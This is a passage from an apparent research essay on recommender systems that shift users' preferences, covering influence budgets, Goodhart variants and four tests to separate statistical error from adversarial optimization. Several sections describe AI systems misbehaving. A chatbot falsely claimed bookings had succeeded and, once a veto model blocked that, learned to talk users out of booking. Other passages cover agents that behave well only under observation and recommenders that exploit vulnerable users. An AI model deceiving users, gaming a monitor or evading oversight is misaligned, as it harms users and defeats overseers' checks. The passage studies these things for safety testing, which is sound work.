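For someone who starts at 0.2, with c = 2, the highest-scoring opinion is 0.4 if e = 1 and 0.8 if e = 1.5. If e is 2 or more, a more extreme opinion always scores higher. So a penalty that is too weak can fail completely, and even one strong enough to prevent runaway extremism may let the recommender double or quadruple the strength of someone's views.

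### A budget for cumulative influence

A hard limit avoids this trade-off, because no amount of engagement can justify exceeding it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a limit under the name "bounded influence". At each time t, they compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

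where θ_t stands for the preferences and d is some measure of distance. The system may not let the sum of all the Δ_t exceed a budget B, or let any single Δ_t exceed a cap δ_max. The baseline can vary with the purpose. For a feed it might be minimal intervention, while for teaching software it might be a human tutor.

Because the budget adds up the distance at every step, a small change that lasts can use more of it than a larger change that fades. With a budget of 5, a shift of 0.1 uses up the whole budget after 50 steps, while a shift of 0.2 that disappears after ten steps uses only 2. This is useful because short experiments easily miss slow changes. But a person who happily keeps a new taste keeps using up the budget, so the system would have to avoid the change in the first place or eventually steer them back.

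The formula has two further weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits a person's distance from the baseline, so the system could move someone all the way to the cap in one step. The formula also compares average preferences, so a policy that is equally likely to push someone 0.5 to the left or 0.5 to the right has a measured influence of zero. Averaging the distances from the baseline instead would fix this second problem.

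Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and both limits for others to choose, and they report no experiment. They concede that a baseline without intervention doesn't suit people whose preferences are already on a harmful course, such as those with an addiction. Keeping these people close to the baseline would preserve the addiction.

*Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control* (2026) constrains utility instead. Its method predicts aspects of a user's future activity, such as how concentrated it will be on one category, and steers it towards a chosen target. The system departs from a strong ordinary recommender only if it finds an alternative with at least as much utility. A platform might readily adopt a safeguard that never reduces utility, but such a safeguard would have ruled out the 30% loss of engagement in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. The method also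 works for any target the operator sets, so a company could use it to narrow people's tastes as easily as to broaden them.

### Adaptive policies for users

Users can also limit the influence themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, analyzed a single user who clicks only at certain times. Their later paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, adds a social network and a simple adaptive rule. The user tracks how far their opinion has moved from where it began. Whenever the distance reaches a tolerance δ, they divide their probability of clicking by a fixed number κ.

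In one of the paper's simulations, everyone starts with an opinion of −1 and the platform always recommends content at +1. One user adapts by clicking less. This user has a tolerance of 0.35 and a click probability that starts at 0.9 and is divided by 1.2 at each reduction. Ten reductions bring it down to about 0.15. According to the paper's formulas, a user who kept clicking 90% of the time would end up with an average opinion of about 0.02, while the adaptive user ends up at about −0.78. The adaptive user doesn't return to −1 because their neighbours still click on everything and influence their opinion.

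The rule can only reduce clicking, so in the long run it protects people by having them give up the feed. It also requires them to know how far their opinions have moved, which is difficult if the change feels like their own idea. If the platform occasionally tries other content, it may find something closer to the user's views, which gives the user less reason to withdraw. But one adaptive user among 100 barely affects the platform's click rate, so a few such users would give it little reason to change.

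### Tests on real users

No published study appears to have tested either removing the incentive or penalizing the shift on real users, and no platform appears to have announced using either. The work closest to industry is *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Meta. Their recommender balances clicks against harm while accounting for its recommendations' effect on people's tendency to consume harmful content. It did better than the alternatives on both clicks and harm, but only in a simulation that started from real film data.

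Google's ad auction subtracts a cost for lasting changes in users, but that cost protects the company's long-term revenue. A penalty on profitable changes would reduce that revenue.

Tests on recorded data can't show how a new recommender would change users, because the users in the data were responding to the old one. *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control* includes such a test, which compares the items its method would have shown with what users later responded to.

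A well-meant intervention can have the opposite of its intended effect. In a live experiment between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and that the increase lasted for weeks afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the campaign correcting the recommender's low estimate of some users' interest in celebrities. A model of users trained on the platform's earlier logs might also have underestimated that interest.

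## Are these harms statistical errors or adversarial optimization?

The short-video platform underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, a statistical error that the users' clicks corrected. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender failed differently, in that more data about its users would probably have helped it polarize them. Researchers disagree about whether the two kinds of failure need different methods, or even different fields.

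### Sampling, averaging and retraining

Suppose a safeguard fails on one in every 10,000 possible sequences of recommendations. A tester who tries 1,000 sequences at random has about a 90% chance of finding no failure. Missing the failures may be acceptable if the recommender picks sequences for reasons unrelated to them, because users will rarely see a bad one. But a training process that tries 50,000 sequences has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the failures earn a higher score, the recommender will learn to use them all the time. An estimate of one in 10,000 would still be correct for random sequences, but it would no longer describe what users see.

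Engineers can also reduce some statistical errors by averaging, which does nothing against a consistent strategy. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. If a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging 16 answers cuts its total error from 0.20 to 0.05. If the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.04, the error falls only to about 0.16.

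A recommender that has learned plan B does the same thing every time, so its failure is bias. The medical model that underestimated the risk to asthma patients was also biased, since averaging its predictions wouldn't help and its designers would need better data. We therefore can't use the distinction between bias and variance to separate adversarial optimization from statistical error.

Developers usually correct a consistent error by retraining the system. The essay *Low stakes alignment* argues that if no single decision can do much damage, developers can focus on average performance. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but if developers keep retraining it on new data, it adapts and the total harm from its mistakes stays small.

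A feed seems to fit this description because one bad video rarely does much harm, but small changes in a person can add up, as in plan B. Retraining can also make things worse. In the ten-item example, only three rounds of retraining turned a system that made one choice at a time into one that carried out plan B. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of drift, a wrong prediction can be self-fulfilling, so the system appears to have adapted well.

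### Researchers who want different methods

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, distinguish "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment. They argue that a definition of misalignment without this distinction isn't useful, because it "deems all technology as un-safe". They prove that, by their definition, most learning algorithms then in use don't have the strategic problem, though they warn that careless use of the same technology could lead to it. Their result doesn't cover every algorithm, and YouTube had already tested recommenders with long-horizon rewards by then.

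*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the two kinds of harm can call for opposite remedies. Researchers worried about incompetence may want language models to invent fewer facts, while those worried about AI systems seizing control may object to such work "precisely because" it makes the systems more competent. Recommenders present a similar conflict. A more accurate recommender shows people fewer things they dislike, but in Krueger and colleagues' simulation only fairly accurate recommenders seemed to pick up the incentive to change their users.

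Testing is another reason to separate statistical errors from adversarial optimization. According to Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure*, most research on car safety assumes that a car that tests well is probably safe. With an intelligent agent, it is hard to tell "behaving well" from "appearing to behave well". The post gives the example of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while he was hiding his drug use. This is a strong reason to use different tests for an agent that can recognize a test and has something to hide, but it doesn't obviously apply to a ranker that would recommend the same videos whether or not an engineer was watching.

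*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. A system is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic" reasons that its designers wouldn't endorse, meaning factors that the system could in principle predict. A mistake depends on something outside the system, as when a system jokes about death with no information that the user is at a funeral. Similarly, a feed makes a mistake if it shows whisky adverts to someone who has just given up drinking and nothing in its data reveals this. If it shows the adverts because the person's history predicts a relapse, the reason is intrinsic.

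Under that paper's definition, a system is misaligned only if it causes harm "knowingly", but what the system knows includes whatever is present in the training process. A recommender could therefore be misaligned without having any concept of a person. The definition avoids arguments about whether software has intentions, but it also groups such a recommender with agents that deliberately deceive their developers.

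### Researchers who reject the divide

Some researchers object to separating work on today's systems from work on catastrophic risk. Casper wrote *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* in reply to a post by Paul Christiano, who feared that companies would use alignment methods to make their products extremely inoffensive, which would turn people against alignment. Casper accepted that concern but rejected the general idea that the two kinds of work are separate. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field is best understood as having no sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and others.

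AI ethics and AI safety researchers work differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers from the two fields. For example, only the ethics papers discussed involving affected people in design, while most work on the internal workings of models appeared only in the safety papers. These differences could reflect the problems themselves or just the training and interests of the people who study them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) considers closer integration of the fields necessary and feasible, and proposes shared research programmes and venues.

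Recommenders are a good case for studying unfair outcomes and optimization together. Someone who studies only unfair outcomes might notice that a feed harms teenagers but not ask whether training selected the behaviour, while someone who studies only optimization might find an incentive in a diagram and never check whether any teenager was affected.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object to the way safety researchers define their problems. They compared the field's standard categories with real failures, including the death of a woman hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018. US investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture, because managers could have monitored the test drivers and rarely did, although the software's failure to identify the woman looks like a statistical error. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update also had an organizational cause,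 since the company launched it despite some expert testers' doubts.

Raji and Dobbe want researchers to validate safety problems against real cases, because "a theoretical or speculative model can only go so far". They list "new forms of addiction to personalized content" among the failures AI has already caused, but they give that example less support than their own standard requires. The recommender case they examine is a lawsuit over the privacy of Netflix users' records, and they mention screen addiction only in passing.

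Much of this disagreement is about whether present harms and future catastrophes belong together, which is a separate question from whether statistical errors and adversarial optimization need different methods. A recommender in use today could exploit its users, and a far more capable system could still fail at random. Hägele and colleagues found that variance accounted for a larger share of language models' errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. They predict that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

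Tech Policy Press' *The blind spot in AI safety* interprets Hägele and colleagues' paper as implying that organizations should concentrate on preventing accidents, and objects that this conclusion "does not follow" from the measurements. Hägele and colleagues also make reward hacking and badly specified goals a higher priority for research. They tested tasks whose objective was close to what they wanted, such as a correct answer or code that passed its tests. They worry that where the objective is wrong, this mismatch will come to account for most of the error as models improve. Engagement is a much looser measure of what a user wants, so their results on science questions don't imply that a more capable recommender would mostly fail at random.

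### Four ways for engagement to fail

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. Engagement can fail as a measure in all four ways, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects for noise. Suppose satisfaction and random noise follow bell curves of equal width, and engagement is their sum. A video whose engagement is 4 points above average will be about 2 points above average in satisfaction. It is still a good choice, but not as good as its engagement suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, because a statistician can adjust the estimate for the expected noise.

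The extremal variant occurs when optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. People who watch for 40 minutes may be happier with a service than people who watch for ten, but this doesn't tell us whether someone who watches for nine hours is happier still. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the first, since the system may behave well and then suddenly stop doing so.

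In the causal variant, acting on the system changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses wind speed measurements to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they alter the wind. This can happen even if the planner understands the relationship perfectly. Drift works in much the same way. Jiang and colleagues' Oracle had exact information about its users' interests, but its recommendations still changed the interests they were meant to serve.

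The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into types, including the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The incentive led people to change something the officials had treated as fixed. In plan B, the company rewards clicks, and the ranker responds by changing the user's taste. Creators who make angrier posts because the ranking favours such posts fit the story even better.

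In the other type, adversarial misalignment, the agent acts "knowing the regulator will apply different selection pressure" based on the measure. Unlike a cobra breeder, who only has to respond to the reward, this agent has to consider how someone else will use the measure. For example, an AI system might behave well during tests because it expects engineers to select on the results.

Optimizing a measure further doesn't always make matters worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

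Suppose 5 of 1,000 videos are compulsive, meaning people watch them far longer than any others and regret it. If a platform picks the 500 videos with the highest watch time, 1% of them are compulsive. If it picks the top ten, half are, and if it picks the top five, all of them are. Harm rises sharply as the platform selects more strictly for watch time, even though it hasn't changed anyone's tastes and no one is trying to manipulate its selection.

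### Safe but not secure

In their paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt borrow a distinction from computing between safe systems, which withstand ordinary accidents, and secure systems, which withstand malicious attackers. Requiring someone to type "Delete my_repo" before they erase a software project makes the project safer, because few people type that by accident, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who can type it too. Requiring a secret password instead helps against both accidents and attacks.

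According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), aviation, chemistry and power grids have long treated safety and security as separate objectives, as have negotiators of nuclear treaties. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two by cause, with safety covering unintentional failures and security covering intentional attacks. A recommender's harms are hard to classify this way, because training can find them without anyone intending them.

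Farquhar and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating an incentive as a kind of intention. In their terms, people's preferences are secure if a system with an incentive to change them can't easily do harm, and safe if a system without that incentive is unlikely to do harm. They call manipulation of users' preferences "archetypal" of settings that are safe but not secure. If they are right, removing the incentive removes most of the danger, because most of it comes from the search.

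Their own simulation doesn't fit this description, since even random recommendations changed readers' interests. They also point out that nobody can prove a manipulable system completely safe, because a system with no incentive to manipulate might by chance do exactly what a manipulator would. Safety is therefore a matter of degree, like the one-in-10,000 failure rate above, and it can vary between people. A single betting advert shown at random may have no effect on most users but a large effect on someone trying to stop gambling.

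### Four tests

The labels "statistical error" and "adversarial optimization" become more useful if engineers can test for them. Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. Would the behaviour vanish if influence on users brought no reward?
2. Does it grow as engineers optimize the system harder?
3. Does it concentrate on vulnerable people?
4. Does it adapt to detection?

In the table, "simulation" includes mathematical models and chatbots trained on simulated users. "By definition" marks answers that follow from the description of the system, and "depends" marks answers that vary between systems of that kind.

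| System | 1. Vanishes without the reward | 2. Grows with optimization | 3. Concentrates on vulnerable people | 4. Adapts to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased prediction from skewed data | No (by definition) | Depends on the data | The harm can (real medical records) | No (by definition) |
| Feedback drift | No (simulation) | Usually (simulation) | The harm does, but not the initial treatment (simulation) | Unknown |
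| Long-horizon recommender | Probably (simulation) | Yes (simulation) | Yes, on users it can influence (simulation) | Unknown |
| Chatbot trained on user approval | Mostly (simulation) | Yes (simulation) | Yes (simulation) | Yes, through training (simulation) |
| Agent that knowingly evades oversight | Depends on its goal | Depends on the agent | Depends on its goal | Yes (by definition) |

None of the results in the table were shown in real use. The closest is the medical model, which learned from real patients' records, but it would have caused harm only if a hospital had relied on its predictions. The first and last rows are mainly for comparison. Experiments on feeds can't show how common the kind of agent in the last row is.

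The first test is the most informative, and it resembles the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering. "Probably" appears in the table because they inferred the result without retraining the system. "Mostly" is used for the chatbot because Williams and colleagues' original model already gave some bad advice and often agreed with users about politics. Training a copy for the same number of rounds on ratings randomly shuffled between replies would be a cleaner comparison.

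The second test doesn't distinguish drift from exploitation. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, better predictions sped up drift regardless of the incentive. Harm can also grow with optimization even when nobody's preferences change, as with the compulsive videos. A positive result rules out only errors that shrink as the system improves.

The third test needs care because almost any failure harms some people more than others. Suppose two users in Dean and Morgenstern's model start with the same slight lean towards politics, but one is five times as impressionable (η = 0.1 versus 0.02). After 20 political items, the more impressionable user's affinity for cookery has fallen from 0.69 to 0.14, and the other's to 0.54. The recommender showed both users the same items, so it didn't target either of them.

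A better version of the test would therefore compare how a system treats two people who have the same current tastes but differ in how easily it can influence them. The chatbot's different treatment of gullible users comes closest to this. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation doesn't make this comparison, because the one user whom the recommender couldn't influence also had different starting tastes.

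The evidence for the fourth test comes from the booking chatbot. When a second model vetoed conversations in which the chatbot falsely claimed success, training sometimes led the chatbot to talk users out of booking instead. Facebook's experiment with borderline videos is a weak comparison from real use. It gave no sign that the ranker had found a way around the lower scores, but it lasted only three weeks and wasn't designed to detect a workaround.

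### Optimization without an opponent

These results suggest an intermediate class of systems that exploit weaknesses because doing so raises their score, but don't anticipate what their overseers will do. A long-horizon recommender that had learned plan B would belong to this class. So would Williams and colleagues' chatbot, unless it could also recognize and evade oversight. Manheim and Garrabrant's two types of adversarial failure support the distinction, since one of them, the cobra effect, requires only a response to an incentive.

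A dialogue in *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* raises an objection to treating such systems as adversaries. A pessimist says that a superintelligent system would search for ways to break every safety measure. A sceptic replies that this is true of a misaligned superintelligence, but asks why there would be one. For the intermediate class, the pressure comes from training. The veto removed one rewarded behaviour from the booking chatbot's training data, and training then reinforced another that the veto model missed. This could happen without the chatbot having any information about the veto model.

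Engineers could test whether a system belongs in this class by adding a monitor whose verdicts never affect training, deployment or anything else the system can detect, and telling the system about the monitor in only some of the trials. A system that merely learned from past rewards should behave the same whether or not it is told. If a system behaves better only when told about the monitor, it may be adjusting to its overseers. A feed that reads only clicks and watch time can't receive such a message, which is one reason to expect that ordinary rankers don't evade oversight this way. The test is more useful for chatbots, though a chatbot might also behave better simply because the message reminds it of the rules.

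Engineers can learn a lot from watching a system in the intermediate class, because it has no incentive to hide its bad behaviour when observed. They can also rerun its training with a different reward and compare the results. But they can't rely on a fixed filter if the filter's outputs feed back into training.

The objection to this class is that its name could hide how little anyone knows about feeds in use. Putting a feed in the class means claiming that training selected the feed's effects on people, and the table's evidence for that is all from simulations. The four tests are also easier to pass in a simulation, because researchers choose how users respond, and some chose users whom a recommender could profitably influence. A regulator who reads that recommenders are "optimization without an opponent" might reasonably assume that someone has measured this selection on YouTube or TikTok.

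Wrongly labeling a harm as adversarial optimization could also lead to the wrong remedy, since removing an incentive may do little about drift. But platforms hold most of the data needed to tell whether the label fits, so refusing to consider adversarial optimization until there is field evidence would reward them for not looking. The label is justified as a reason to run certain tests on a feed, but not as a description of that feed until someone has run them.

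### Which tests suit which class

Testers can check for biased predictions by comparing a representative sample of predictions with what actually happened. They should report results separately for each group, because an average can hide a serious error in a small group. A random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. If the errors are consistent, engineers need data from the cases the original records left out or misrepresented.

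Measuring drift requires tests that last long enough for the recommender and its users to influence each other. For example, users could spend several months on different feeds and then choose from the fixed menu described earlier. These tests don't require access to the recommender's reward, because they measure how much people change, not why.

Optimization can produce these harms without an opponent, so testers should search for harmful cases as well as sample users. They could train a second system to find the users and histories for which the recommender does the most harm, much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained adversaries against a model of human players. They should also retrain the recommender without the reward for influencing users, and try several planning horizons to see whether the behaviour becomes stronger as the system plans further ahead. They should keep at least one detector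 out of training and decisions about which version to launch, so that it doesn't become another objective.

An agent that may knowingly evade oversight requires more caution, because its good behaviour in a test could be part of the evasion. Testers need situations that the agent can't distinguish from real use, and evidence that doesn't depend on its outward behaviour. Monitoring a model's written reasoning and analysing the circuits inside it are attempts to get such evidence, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found both methods only in the safety literature. Until those methods are reliable, developers also have to limit what the agent could do if it passed every test but was still unsafe. Most of these precautions would be wasted on a ranker that can only reorder videos. They would matter if a platform handed its feed to a general-purpose agent that could read the company's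 safety reports and change its own recommendations in response.
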